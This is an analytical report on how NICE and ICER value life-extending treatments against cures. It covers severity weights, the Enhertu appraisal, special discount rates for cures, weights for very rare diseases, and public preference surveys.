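It did not lead to a low enough price for Enhertu (trastuzumab deruxtecan), a drug for HER2-low advanced breast cancer, which has low levels of the protein that the drug targets. Breast Cancer Now's *We respond to NICE Board decision to not make changes* says that in the drug's main trial, it kept the disease from worsening for 4.8 months longer than chemotherapy did. NICE rejected Enhertu in 2024, and about 1,000 patients missed out on it.

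The manufacturers, AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo, argued that NICE had wrongly classed the cancer as medium severity, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down*. AstraZeneca's UK president blamed "the rigid application of a flawed methodology". The charity Breast Cancer Now complained that the classification left less room to negotiate a price.

The charity was right that medium severity left less room on price than the end-of-life rule had. Medium severity carries a weight of 1.2, which at the time raised the top of NICE's range from £30,000 to £36,000 per QALY. NICE had approved drugs at around £50,000 per QALY under the end-of-life rule, so a company that had planned for the old limit would have had to accept a cost per QALY about 28% lower.

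NICE replied that the price was too high for the benefit, even after the severity weight and an allowance for benefits that the QALY calculation missed. It pointed out that its previous 21 decisions on breast cancer treatments had all been positive, including the one on talazoparib, which had gone through the same process earlier that year. It also argued that nobody could assume Enhertu would have got a weight of 1.7 under the old rule, because not every end-of-life drug did.

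This last argument is weaker than it looks. NICE's review gives 1.122 as the average weight under the old rule, across 463 decisions of which 81 met the end-of-life criteria. That is the average if all 81 had a weight of 1.7 and the others had 1. Either nearly every end-of-life drug got the maximum, or NICE's analysts assumed so when they checked that the change was neutral. NICE's argument about the price is stronger. A higher weight would have let the manufacturers charge more, which would have left less money for other patients, and they could have secured approval at any time by charging less.

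In September 2026 NICE reversed its decision and recommended Enhertu in final draft guidance (Dowdall, 2026, *Breast cancer drug Enhertu recommended for NHS use*). The drug had been available in Scotland for almost three years. One News Page's *NHS approves Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer in England* (2026) attributes the reversal to a pricing deal, and puts the drug's average benefit at seven extra months. NICE's standard threshold had also risen by then. Commercial terms are usually confidential, so it's hard to know how much the deal and the higher threshold each contributed. The approval doesn't show whether the severity weights were right, because NICE hadn't changed them.

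### What changed in 2026

The threshold rise of April 2026 applies before the severity weight, so the weight multiplies it:

| Severity weight | Effective range per QALY before April 2026 | Effective range since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £20,000–£30,000 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| 1.2 | £24,000–£36,000 | £30,000–£42,000 |
| 1.7 | £34,000–£51,000 | £42,500–£59,500 |

The limit for the most severe diseases is now higher than it was under the end-of-life rule. For dying patients with a weight of 1.2, who are the larger group, the limit is still about £8,000 below the old £50,000.

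NICE's manual requires analysts to show how each weighted decision affects total health, with and without the weight, so that the opportunity cost stays visible.

The higher quality-of-life values that NICE adopted in August 2026 also affect the shortfalls, because they increase both the QALYs that healthy people can expect and the QALYs that patients have under current care. For a cancer that kills quickly, the first increase is larger because it covers many more years. In the analysis that NICE published for consultation, absolute shortfall for cancer drugs rose by 0.55 QALYs on average, while proportional shortfall hardly changed. For other diseases, both shortfalls usually fell. When patients live for a long time in poor health, the new values bring their QALYs closer to those of the general population.

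This rarely changes the weight. Of 57 past decisions, only two would have received a lower weight. The analysts had picked 18 of the 57 because they qualified for a weight or were close to a cut-off. The average patient was 4 years old in one of the two affected decisions and 60 in the other. Most weights depend on proportional shortfall, which the new values affect less.

NICE has not revised the weights themselves. Its board decided in September 2024 to keep them, and to investigate only if the running average fell below 1.10 for two consecutive quarters. A larger study of public preferences, which could inform new weights, entered its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). The study might well lead to more generous numbers. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and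 Wales*, an earlier survey of 990 people, suggests that public concern begins at smaller shortfalls than NICE's cut-offs. But more generous numbers in the same table would still give an extension and a cure the same weight for the same patients. To change the ratio between the values of the two treatments, NICE would have to let the weight depend on how much a treatment benefits patients, as it already does for very rare diseases.

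## Rules that favour cures and very large health gains

NICE's weights for very rare diseases grow with the size of the health gain, so they favour a cure over a life-prolonging treatment even when both are for the same patients. NICE also allows a lower discount rate for some cures, which has a similar effect. In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), the non-profit that uses equal-value life-years, has special methods for one-off treatments that might be cures, but these do more to restrain the price of cures than to reward them.

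### A lower discount rate for some cures

At NICE's usual rate of 3.5%, a year in full health 30 years from now counts as 0.36 QALYs. At 1.5% it counts as 0.64. Under the current manual, NICE's committees may consider an analysis at the lower rate if a treatment meets three conditions:

- Without it, patients would die or live with very severe impairment.
- It will probably return them to full health or close to it.
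- The benefits are likely to last for a very long period.

The committee must also be confident that there is a "highly plausible case" that the benefits will last, and it must consider irrecoverable costs, which the NHS can't get back if the treatment stops working. Either the company's model must include these costs properly or a commercial deal must reduce them. The lower rate applies to costs as well as health.

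Before 2022, a very long period normally meant at least 30 years. NICE removed the 30-year threshold because of a possible equality problem, presumably because few older patients can expect to live 30 more years.

The table shows the QALYs from extra years in full health, with the first year counted in full:

| Years gained | QALYs at 3.5% | QALYs at 1.5% | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
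| 10 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 9% |
| 40 | 22.1 | 30.4 | 37% |
| 70 | 26.9 | 43.8 | 63% |

A drug that adds one year gains nothing from the lower rate, and wouldn't qualify for it anyway. The drug is worth 1/22 as much as a cure that adds 40 healthy years at a 3.5% discount rate, 1/30 as much at 1.5%, and 1/40 as much without discounting. So the lower rate removes only part of the advantage that ordinary discounting gives to short extensions.

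If the NHS pays the whole cost of the 40-year cure at the start, the most it would pay at £35,000 per QALY rises from about £770,000 to £1.06 million.

Committees rarely accept the lower rate. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, by May 2019 they had accepted it in full only once, for a drug for neuroblastoma, an aggressive childhood cancer, and in part for one treatment for a very rare disease. In *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, Maloney and Afentou found 14 appraisals between 2007 and March 2026 whose final guidance mentioned the rate, and only four met the conditions.

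In some of the other ten, the argument about discounting failed because the company wanted different rates for costs and health. In others, the disease had already done permanent damage, so patients could not return to full health, or the evidence was too limited to show that the benefits would last. NICE still recommended 93% of the 14 treatments, including most of those for which the discounting argument failed.

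Gene therapies, which often promise a lifetime of benefit from one dose, have not done much better. *Too Advanced for STA, Too Common for HST* covers 17 NICE assessments of gene therapies. The lower rate featured in two of the six assessments under the rare-disease programme and in none of the 11 standard appraisals.

NICE states that for treatments that can cure, such as the neuroblastoma drug, this approach means the NHS pays prices about 10% higher on average, well below the 37% in the table. The 10% figure may come from a test that O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021) describe in *NICE's Discounting Review*. They report that NICE applied the lower rate to a small sample of drugs and found that the cost per QALY fell by 9% on average, which would allow a price about 10% higher. If so, the figure applies to typical drugs and understates how much the lower rate can raise the price of a lifelong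 cure.

### Weights that rise with the gain

NICE assesses treatments for some very rare, severe diseases in a separate programme, with a much higher limit of £100,000 per QALY. NICE says the limit is higher because it is hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for very small groups of patients. The 2026 threshold rise did not affect this programme.

A treatment can cost more than £100,000 per QALY if there is compelling evidence that it produces a large gain. The weight is 1 for a lifetime gain of up to 10 QALYs per patient and 3 for a gain of 30 or more. Between those points, it is a tenth of the gain. A treatment that adds 20 QALYs therefore gets a weight of 2, and the NHS may pay up to £200,000 per QALY. NICE doesn't apply a separate severity weight, because it only selects severe diseases for the programme.

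The rule doesn't specify whether committees should discount the gain before looking up the weight. Discounting first wouldn't be sensible, because hardly any treatment could then earn the top weight. At a rate of 3.5%, even an endless life in full health adds up to just under 30 QALYs.

Suppose babies with a rare inherited disease die within weeks under current care. A life-prolonging drug would give them two years at a quality weight of 0.8, and a gene therapy would give them 25 years at the same quality.

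| | Life-prolonging drug | Gene therapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QALYs gained, undiscounted | 1.6 | 20 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| QALYs gained, discounted at 3.5% | 1.57 | 13.6 |
| Weighted QALYs | 1.57 | 27.3 |
| Most the NHS would normally pay | £157,000 | £2.73 million |

Weighting reduces the drug's value from about 1/9 of the gene therapy's to about 1/17. If the cure gained 30 QALYs or more, weighting would reduce the drug's relative value to a third of its unweighted level.

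This is the reverse of diminishing marginal utility. Leaving discounting aside, a gain of 10 QALYs counts as 10, a gain of 20 counts as 40, and a gain of 30 counts as 90. The second ten QALYs are worth three times as much as the first ten. The weight also favours concentrating health in a few people. A gain of 20 QALYs for one baby counts as 40, but the same total shared equally among ten babies with the same disease, at two QALYs each, would count as only 20.

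### One-off therapies in the United States

ICER's *Adapted Value Assessment Methods for High-Impact “Single and Short-Term Therapies” (SSTs)* (2022) sets out special methods for treatments that patients receive once, or over less than a year, and that could bring substantial benefits for the rest of their lives. A treatment can qualify if it halts a disease or eradicates it. A cure that patients have to keep taking does not qualify, because ICER thinks its ordinary methods can handle it. One-off therapies are difficult to assess because the health system pays at the start for benefits that may take decades to arrive.

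Trials usually follow patients for only a few years. If the survival curve levels off, some patients may be cured, and ICER normally uses a cure proportion model. This model divides patients into cured and uncured groups and estimates the size of each from the shape of the curve. When the trial is too short to show whether the curve has levelled off, ICER runs several kinds of survival model and presents the range of results.

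The less likely a cure is to work, the more a reliable extension of life is worth relative to it, even without any special weight. For the imaginary cancer patient at the start of this report, a cure that was certain to work added 15.4 QALYs and the life-prolonging drug added 0.45, about 3% as much. If the cure worked for only 45% of patients and did nothing for the rest, its average gain would be 6.9 QALYs, and the drug would be worth 6.5% as much.

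ICER adds an optimistic and a conservative scenario to its main estimate, changing only the assumptions about clinical benefit, such as how long it lasts or how many patients benefit. When ICER knows the price, it also calculates how long the benefit would have to last for the treatment to be cost-effective. For example, a treatment that costs $1.5 million and adds 0.8 QALYs a year would need to work for about 15 years to meet a limit of $150,000 per QALY. An appraisal committee that has seen three years of data can then ask whether the benefit is likely to last another 12.

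Unlike NICE, ICER discounts cures at the same 3% rate as everything else, because it sees no convincing reason to treat one-off therapies differently and wants its results to be comparable.

ICER's most unusual step concerns savings. If a one-off treatment ends the need for expensive care, standard analysis credits the treatment with all the money saved, and this can justify an enormous price. Chapman, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Overvalue Potential Cures*, tested ways of limiting the credit. Three of the four researchers worked at ICER. The table gives the highest price that would meet the $150,000 limit for three treatments:

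| Treatment | All savings credited | Savings capped at $150,000 a year | Half the savings credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical one-off treatment for haemophilia A | $86 million | $3.6 million | $41 million |
| Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy | $899,000 | $825,000 | $504,000 |
| Yescarta (axicabtagene ciloleucel) for lymphoma | $424,000 | $424,000 | $340,000 |

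The haemophilia treatment adds only 0.2 QALYs compared with existing care, worth $30,000 at the limit. Almost all of the $86 million comes from avoiding existing care that costs about $90 million over a lifetime. If that care is overpriced, the new treatment's price will be inflated too. Capping the savings addresses this directly, whereas splitting them in half still leaves a price of $41 million.

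Another reason to share savings is that the usual limit on a drug company's share may not apply to gene therapies. A company normally keeps much of the benefit while its patent lasts, and patients and insurers get more once cheap copies appear. Chapman and colleagues point out that gene therapies may never have cheap copies, so the company might keep its share permanently.

ICER uses both the cap and the 50/50 split, though it calls the split arbitrary. It may base its recommended price on one of them if savings account for much of the ordinary price and nobody has shown that the existing care is good value. Neither method changes the number of QALYs a treatment provides, so neither affects the relative credit of an extension. Chapman and colleagues also tried halving the credited QALYs, a method ICER did not adopt. Halving them cut Yescarta's price to $66,000 and left no positive price at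 which Zolgensma would meet the limit.

A life-prolonging drug can look like poor value even if the company gives it away, because patients who live longer may need more months of expensive care. NICE allows its committees to consider an additional analysis that leaves out these background care costs.

### The case for favouring cures

Ordinary discounting shrinks the value of healthy years far in the future, which cures are best at providing. At 3.5% a year, giving a child 70 healthy years is worth only 4.8 QALYs more than giving an adult 40. Besley (2022) recommends that assessments of gene therapies cover the patient's whole lifetime and test how far the result depends on the discount rate.

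One large gain may also be worth more than many small gains that add up to the same amount. A child who survives into adulthood can finish school, have a career and perhaps raise a family, and short extensions for ten other children would make none of that possible. ICER's *Value Assessment Framework* mentions the related argument that ordinary quality-of-life measures miss the well-being patients and families get from being free of a disease. ICER doesn't quantify this, and justifying a bonus as large as NICE's would require evidence that the public shares the view.

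The argument about lasting benefits is sound, but it doesn't support a special discount rate for cures. Vaccines, screening and treatments that partly relieve a lifelong disease also produce benefits far in the future. If discounting at 3.5% undervalues such benefits, it does so whether or not they come from a cure.

### The dispute over NICE's discount rate

O'Mahony and colleagues object to the special discount rate because they think special pleading influenced NICE and the eligibility conditions are arbitrary. NICE first made an exception for mifamurtide, a treatment for bone cancer in children and young people, and later turned it into a general rule. Under this rule, a healthy year three decades away counts as 0.64 QALYs if the patient's treatment restores near-full health, but only 0.36 if the treatment falls somewhat short of that.

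NICE's review of discounting reportedly concluded that a favourable discount rate is a poor way to express a preference for certain treatments and that an explicit weight would be better, but NICE kept the special rate. A weight would at least be visible, and committees could apply it to the health that other patients lose as well as to the health gained.

In 2021 NICE also concluded that the evidence supported a discount rate of 1.5% for all treatments. Its standard rate of 3.5% came from the Treasury, which includes two percentage points for a "wealth effect" because people will probably be richer in future and an extra pound will matter less to them. An extra year of health won't matter less just because they are richer, and without the wealth effect the rate is 1.5%. But NICE kept the standard rate at 3.5% because a change could affect NHS spending in ways that it said were beyond the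 scope of its review.

O'Mahony and colleagues also support a general rate of about 1.5%, but they base it on the government's borrowing cost after inflation. That cost had been under 1% for a decade and was below zero when they wrote, so a rise would weaken their argument.

A lower discount rate for everyone would make many treatments look cheaper per QALY without increasing the NHS budget. O'Mahony and colleagues therefore argue that the threshold should fall too, but nobody knows by how much. The estimated cost of a QALY to the NHS is surprisingly similar with discounting (£13,142) and without it (£12,936).

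The government had promised drug companies not to change the threshold range before the end of 2023. O'Mahony and colleagues see this promise as putting manufacturers' interests ahead of patients'. They also note that a 2018 government consultation on vaccines proposed a discount rate of 1.5% with a threshold of £15,000. Every drug manufacturer and health charity that responded opposed the key recommendations, mainly because they feared it would be harder for vaccines to pass the cost-effectiveness test, and the government dropped the plan.

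Industry has influenced ICER's methods too. ICER considered crediting one-off therapies with only 12 years of savings, but dropped the idea after public comments that some savings, such as those from preventing Alzheimer's disease, would arrive later. NPC claims credit for the removal of one scenario, probably this one, in *Concerns Raised About ICER's Adapted Value Assessment Methods*. The objection was sound, but dropping the limit also suited manufacturers. The 12-year limit gave the lowest price for Zolgensma, $195,000, of the methods Chapman and colleagues tested on savings alone.

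In 2026 the Treasury cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). If NICE did the same, the value of 40 healthy years would rise from 22.1 to 23.8 QALYs. This would be a much smaller change than the one NICE favoured in 2021. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* reports that some consultation respondents wanted ministers to be able to order a change in NICE's rate, while many others worried about political interference.

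### When the cure might not last

A health service can stop paying for a monthly drug once the drug stops working, but by the time a one-off therapy stops working, the service has already paid for it. ICER also notes concerns that some one-off therapies for haemophilia and childhood blindness could do lasting harm to a patient's prospects by making later treatments less effective.

The evidence for large gains is often weak. Only four of the 17 submissions in *Too Advanced for STA, Too Common for HST* included a randomised trial. Chapman and colleagues used a model of Zolgensma that assumed children would keep for life the movement skills they had at the end of the trials. *NICE's new methods* criticises NICE for accepting more uncertainty about innovative treatments and treatments for rare diseases or children, the groups where claims of a cure are most common.

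Errors in predicting a treatment's health gain become more expensive when the weight rises with the gain. Suppose a company predicts that a treatment for a very rare disease will add 25 QALYs, but it adds only 20, so the prediction is 25% too high. NICE would give the treatment a weight of 2.5 instead of 2 and count 62.5 weighted QALYs instead of 40, before discounting. The NHS could then pay 56% too much.

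## What the public says about short extensions and cures

NICE's end-of-life rule favoured patients with little time left, who usually gained only a few months, while its rule for very rare diseases favours treatments with very large gains. Both rules would be easier to defend if the public agreed with them, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to find out whether it does.

Across the surveys, people would rather give a patient a large gain than a small one, but they don't think doubling the gain more than doubles its value, and they don't value a treatment more just because it is a cure. Results for dying patients differ between surveys, and small changes to the question can change the result.

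### How a choice experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from discrete choice experiments. Researchers describe two patients by a few features, such as how long each will live without treatment and how much treatment would help, and ask which patient the health service should treat if it can afford only one. Each respondent answers several such questions with different features, so the researchers can work out how much each feature influences the choice.

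Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2015), in *Valuing health at the end of life*, used this method to test the end-of-life rule on 3,969 adults in England and Wales, with some funding from NICE. Each person made ten choices. The imaginary patients had between three months and five years to live, and treatment would lengthen their lives by up to a year, improve their health, or both. A typical question might be:

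- Patient A will die in 1 year without treatment. Treatment would add 6 months.
- Patient B will die in 3 years without treatment. Treatment would add 12 months.

Both will be in full health until they die. Which one should the health service treat?

The researchers then fit an equation that gives each patient a score. For patients in full health, it comes to roughly this:

score = 2.39 × years gained − 0.07 × years left without treatment + 0.37 if the patient meets NICE's end-of-life criteria

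The scores predict how many people will choose each patient:

share choosing B = *e*<sup>score of B</sup> / (*e*<sup>score of A</sup> + *e*<sup>score of B</sup>)

Patient A gains 6 months from treatment and scores 1.50, while patient B gains twice as much and scores 2.18, so about 66% of people would be expected to choose B. If B also gained only 6 months, B's score would drop to 0.99 and about 62% would be expected to choose A. People gave A, the dying patient, some priority, but not enough to outweigh B's larger gain.

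### Whether dying patients come first

Shah and colleagues found little evidence of public support for an end-of-life premium. They ranked all 110 possible patients by how likely people were to choose them. The top half would gain an average of 1.2 QALYs from treatment and the bottom half 0.3, but both halves had about two and a quarter years to live without it.

The 0.37 in the equation is still a bonus, worth about two months of healthy life. But it almost disappeared when the researchers defined end of life by life expectancy alone, without requiring a minimum gain. The bonus may have come more from people placing a lower value on gains of a month or two than from their favouring the dying.

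Rowen, Brazier and colleagues (2014) got a very different result from a similar survey of 3,669 people, reported in *Eliciting societal preferences for weighting QALYs according to burden of illness*. They did the work for EEPRU, a research unit funded by the Department of Health. In their main estimate, meeting the end-of-life criteria was worth as much as 3.3 extra QALYs. By that estimate, six healthy months for a dying patient are worth as much as nearly four years for somebody else, compared with eight or nine months in the first survey.

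The disagreement is strange, since Aki Tsuchiya worked on both studies and both teams used similar diagrams. The range of gains probably explains part of it. The largest gain in the other survey was 3.5 QALYs, whereas Rowen and colleagues included gains of up to 63, and a single QALY may not look like much on that scale.

Answers to plainer questions in the same survey also cast doubt on the 3.3 QALY figure. Only 12% of people agreed that the NHS should give priority to extending the lives of patients expected to die soon, rather than treat everyone equally. The most common view was that all patients should have the same priority. At least once, 1,422 people (39%) picked the patients who would end up with the most lifetime health, even though those patients had less to gain and had lost less to their illness. These people may have been choosing the life they would like to have themselves.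 Excluding them changed the size of the end-of-life bonus but didn't remove it.

Excluding the 1,422 respondents did affect the results on burden of illness, which is the number of QALYs that patients lose to their disease. In a practice question where only the burden differed, 51% of all respondents chose the patients who had lost more QALYs, compared with 64% after the exclusion. The main analysis found only a small effect for the full sample, where each QALY lost added as much value as 0.04 QALYs gained.

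A fixed bonus would raise the value of an extension relative to a cure, because adding a constant matters more to a small gain than to a large one. NICE's multiplier could not do this when the same patients might receive either treatment. The drug in the end-of-life example added 0.233 QALYs, or 1/69 as much as a cure that added 16. With the bonus from Shah and colleagues' survey, the drug would be worth about 1/42 as much as the cure. With the bonus from Rowen and colleagues' survey, it would be worth about 1/5 as much.

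Neither fraction is very reliable. The researchers assumed a fixed bonus when they chose their equation, and Rowen and colleagues acknowledge that adding terms in this way may be a limitation. Neither survey let people choose to treat nobody, so the answers don't show how much better a small gain is than no gain. The first survey also offered no life extension longer than a year.

### Large gains and cures

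When Rowen and colleagues ran their survey, the government was planning to pay more for drugs that brought a "step change" in patients' health. Like NICE's weights for very rare diseases, this would have made one large gain worth more than several small gains with the same total. Respondents preferred the several small gains. They valued a larger gain more than a smaller one, but less than in proportion to its size, and only 8% agreed that the NHS should give priority to treatments that help a small number of patients a lot.

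Each extra QALY was worth less as the total gain grew. When the researchers allowed for this, the end-of-life bonus was worth 2.17 QALYs for a very small gain and 4.88 QALYs for a gain of 20. The bonus itself hadn't changed, so an extra QALY on top of 20 must have been worth only about 45% as much as the first.

Ignoring the end-of-life bonus, this would raise the drug's credit from 1/69 to about 1/54. But the curve can't be right for the largest gains, because it peaks at 36 QALYs and then falls, which would make 60 healthy years for a child worth less than 36 healthy years.

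The reason people value large gains less than proportionally also matters. They may think that later years add less to a patient's life, which would be a reason to give short extensions more credit. Or they may think it unfair for one group of patients to get so much while another gets nothing. That kind of fairness is irrelevant when choosing between extending the lives of some patients and curing those same patients. The survey can't separate these motives, because respondents always chose between different groups.

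*Public Preferences for Health Gains and Cures* (Devlin, Shah and Hampson, 2019) reports a choice experiment, done for the research organisation the Office of Health Economics, on whether people value a cure beyond the health it brings. Participants valued large health gains highly but placed no extra value on a treatment for being a cure.

Devlin and colleagues defined a cure strictly, as a treatment that restores both normal life expectancy and full quality of life. A treatment that gave a dying child a normal lifespan with a slight disability would not count. They advise caution for this reason. A looser definition might have produced a different answer, although it's not obvious why people would give extra weight to a near-cure but not to a complete one.

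The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, paid for the study. Its members would benefit from a premium for cures, so the funding gives little reason to doubt the finding that there isn't one. It gives more reason for caution about the researchers' comment that large gains from advanced therapies would "no doubt" be valuable to society even if they fell short of a cure.

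The value of added time also diminishes in much shorter extensions. Baid, Lakdawalla and Finkelstein, in *Societal Preferences for Subsidizing Treatments Targeting Patients With Advanced Illness*, asked 425 people in Singapore about patients with two months to live in very poor health. Respondents chose which treatment, if any, the government should subsidise, from options that added 2 to 12 months. About 70% of respondents fell into a group that valued each further month less than the one before. The others refused to subsidise treatments that added less than two months or left patients with a poor quality of life.

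The larger group was willing to spend between S$16,825 and S$91,027 of public money per patient per month, or roughly S$200,000 to S$1.1 million for a year of life. The treatments differed in their cost to the government, but the choices didn't include other patients who would go without, which may be one reason the sums are so large. Baid and colleagues suggest that Singapore consider cost-effectiveness thresholds that rise with the length of the extension. That is hard to reconcile with their main result, since a group that values each further month less should want to pay less for it.

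### How the question changes the answer

Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2019), in *Valuing health at the end of life*, cite a review that found 8 studies consistent with an end-of-life premium and 11 that were not. They suspected that the results differed partly because of how researchers asked the question, so they tested six versions of a survey on 2,401 people in the UK.

In the basic scenario, one patient is 49 and has a year to live, and the other is 45 and has five years. Without treatment both would die at 50, and treatment would give either of them one more year in good health. People split almost evenly, but changing one detail was enough to tip the balance:

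| Scenario | Treat the patient with one year left | No preference | Treat the patient with five years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Patient with one year left is 69, not 49 | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| Patient with one year left has known for five years | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Respondents imagine facing either situation themselves | 18% | 40% | 41% |

The third row supports Sinclair's suggestion that people care about having time to prepare for death. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2012) had already reported the same effect, based on extra questions at the end of the first survey. Respondents were less likely to choose to treat a patient who had known about the illness for two years than one who had just found out.

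The results also depended on which answers people could give. When people had to pick one of the two patients in the basic scenario, the dying patient was the most common choice, at 39%. When they could say that they had no preference, the dying patient became the least common choice, at 30%. The dying patient's share fell to 27% when the neutral option described tossing a coin as a fair way to decide. Forcing people to choose can therefore make many of them appear to prefer dying patients when they don't.

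Not everyone preferred the larger gain, even when nothing else distinguished the patients. In another scenario, the two patients were identical except that one would gain 6 months and the other 12. Only 56% chose the patient who would gain 12, and 36% had no preference. Some of these people may not have been paying attention, but others probably think the health service shouldn't rank patients by how much they stand to gain.

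### Three moral viewpoints

An average can hide this kind of disagreement. If half the public would give dying patients double weight and the other half would give them no weight, the average weight is 1, which looks like indifference even though nobody holds that view.

Mason, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Is “end of life” a special case?*, looked for groups of people with distinct views on life-extending treatment. In an earlier study by McHugh and colleagues, 59 people had sorted 49 statements about such treatment by how much they agreed with each, and three viewpoints emerged. Mason and colleagues picked 18 statements that distinguished these viewpoints and asked 4,902 people across the UK to rate them.

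- **Value for money (37%):** The NHS should produce the most health it can from its budget and make no special case for the dying.
- **Life is precious (49%):** Patients should get a life-extending treatment if they want it, whatever it costs.
- **Wider benefits (9%):** Treatments should be good value, but the benefits of extra time for patients and families can justify exceptions.

The remaining 5% scored equally on more than one viewpoint.

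The largest group doesn't regard dying patients as a special case either, although its view can sound like support for the end-of-life rule. Its members think everybody should get the treatment they want. In the earlier interviews, some defended this as a political position, arguing that a rich country can afford a larger health budget. No multiplier can represent the group's view, because multipliers are used to set priorities within a fixed budget. Only the smallest group was open to treating the end of life as special.

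The percentages are approximate. Mason and colleagues also asked 134 people to complete the full sorting exercise, and the short survey had placed 74% of them in the right group. The figure was only 44% for the smallest group, so the survey may have undercounted it.

### New evidence on severity

The survey of 990 people on NICE's severity cut-offs used a different method, the person trade-off. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, asked people which of two groups of 100 patients the NHS should treat. One group would lose 20% of its future health and the other would lose more. If someone chose the more severe group, the researchers increased the number of patients in the less severe group until the person no longer minded which one the NHS treated. If that happened at 150 patients, health gains for the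 more severe group had a weight of 1.5.

| Share of future health lost | Median weight in the survey | NICE's weight for that proportional shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.13 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 1.7 |

When Hayes and colleagues asked directly, people said "severe" starts at about 50% and "very severe" at about 65%. NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%.

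Unlike NICE, the survey didn't discount future health, which can make the gap look smaller than it is. If a disease cuts a patient's remaining life from 40 healthy years to 20, she loses 50% of her future health without discounting, but only 33% at NICE's rate of 3.5%. If she instead lived all 40 years at half the quality, she would lose 50% with or without discounting.

The survey's question order and sample also call for caution. The researchers had every respondent start with the most severe group and work down, because people in pilot interviews had based each answer on the previous one. The same habit could have helped produce the flat stretch at 1.75. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 61% having been through higher education, compared with about a third of the population.

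The ABPI also paid for this survey, and this time the result suits its members, because more generous weights would let them charge more. In *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*, the ABPI complains that some treatments get less weight than they did under the end-of-life rule. The survey only partly supports that complaint. Its results suggest spreading extra weight across many more diseases, and its weight for patients who lose 95% of their health is slightly below NICE's.

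NICE heard a more sceptical view when it commissioned a public dialogue on severity in 2025. A research agency recruited 30 people for four workshops, and 23 completed all four. They spent ten hours learning about the rules, questioning experts and acting as a NICE committee. Many accepted from the start that severe diseases deserve extra weight. But most thought life-extending treatments for older people near the end of their lives should not get this extra weight, and many considered palliative care more important.

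Participants changed their minds most when they learned about opportunity cost. Very few had realised that NICE's approval of a treatment brings the NHS no extra money. After learning this, many wanted NICE to use the severity weights rarely and save them for highly effective treatments. They cared whether a treatment cured patients or only managed their symptoms, and they strongly supported giving extra weight to treatments that prevent severe illness. They found NICE's cut-offs and weights arbitrary, and some asked why there was no sliding scale.

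These views are not entirely consistent, since some participants wanted NICE to raise its ordinary threshold, which would increase the opportunity costs that worried them. The organisers never defined "end of life", which covered both old age and terminal illness in the discussions. Participants' scepticism about short extensions may therefore not apply to a 40-year-old with months to live. A group of 23 can reveal people's reasons, but it can't measure how common those reasons are or produce a weight.

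The numbers will have to come from NICE's larger preference study, due by the end of 2027. NICE has recommended that the study examine how preferences depend on the size and type of both the health loss and the health gain. The health gain matters more for comparing an extension with a cure for the same patients, because only a weight based on the gain can change their relative value.

### Whether preferences should set the weights

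Hayes and colleagues argue that bodies such as NICE should reflect the values of the society they act for. In their view, this requires showing how much priority the public wants to give severe disease, not just that it wants to give some. If people would give up two or three units of health elsewhere to provide one unit to severely ill patients, a rule set at four units goes against their wishes, and so does one set at 1.5.

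This is a reasonable demand of a public service, but nobody applies it consistently. In the 2019 experiment, making the dying patient 20 years older changed more answers than any other variation, yet a weight based directly on age could count as unlawful discrimination in the UK. Some questions in the first survey by Shah and colleagues offered the same gain to two patients, one of whom had both a shorter life expectancy and worse health. On average, 66% of people chose to treat the healthier patient with the longer life expectancy. A health service that weighted treatments by this preference would disadvantage people for being ill or disabled.

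Rowen and colleagues set a better standard: a feature should affect the value of a QALY only if there is an ethical argument for it as well as evidence of how much the public thinks it should count. Mason and colleagues similarly deny that the most common viewpoint is the only legitimate basis for policy. On this approach, surveys can help set the size of a weight, but the weight needs a justification beyond majority support.

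The existing surveys disagree too much to set the size of an end-of-life weight. They give better evidence against a bonus for large gains or for cures, because several of them agree on that point. They also support some diminishing value for longer extensions, unless the answers simply reflect a concern for fairness between patients.

Almost all of these questions were about strangers. In the first survey, Shah and colleagues also told respondents that neither patient would have another chance of treatment, so that nobody would choose a few extra months in the hope that a cure would arrive. They thought the extensions under NICE's rule were usually too short for this hope to be realistic. If the extension were longer, or medical progress faster, this hope might be the main reason to want an extension.

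## Hope, risk aversion and living until a better treatment arrives

Ordinary QALY arithmetic uses averages, so a drug that gives every patient six more months counts the same as one that gives 20 more years to one patient in 40 and nothing to the rest. Analysts also usually assume that no better treatment will appear during the extra months. Some health economists reject these simplifications, and dropping them can change how an extension compares with a cure, even for the same patient.

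### A sure extension or a gamble

In 2012 the economist Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues published a study of how cancer patients feel about uncertain survival. Interviewers offered 150 patients one of two choices, which HealthWorks Collective, a healthcare website, describes:

| Scenario | Sure option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced breast cancer | 18 months | Median survival of 12.9 months, with a 10% chance of living beyond 48 months |
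| Advanced melanoma | 24 months | A 20% chance of living beyond 44 months |

The researchers based the gambles on trials of real drugs, invented the sure options, and told patients that average survival was the same for both. Seventy-seven percent of patients chose the gamble, and they would have paid an average of $54,362 for it. The richest quarter would have paid about ten times as much as the poorest, but income made no difference to which option people chose.

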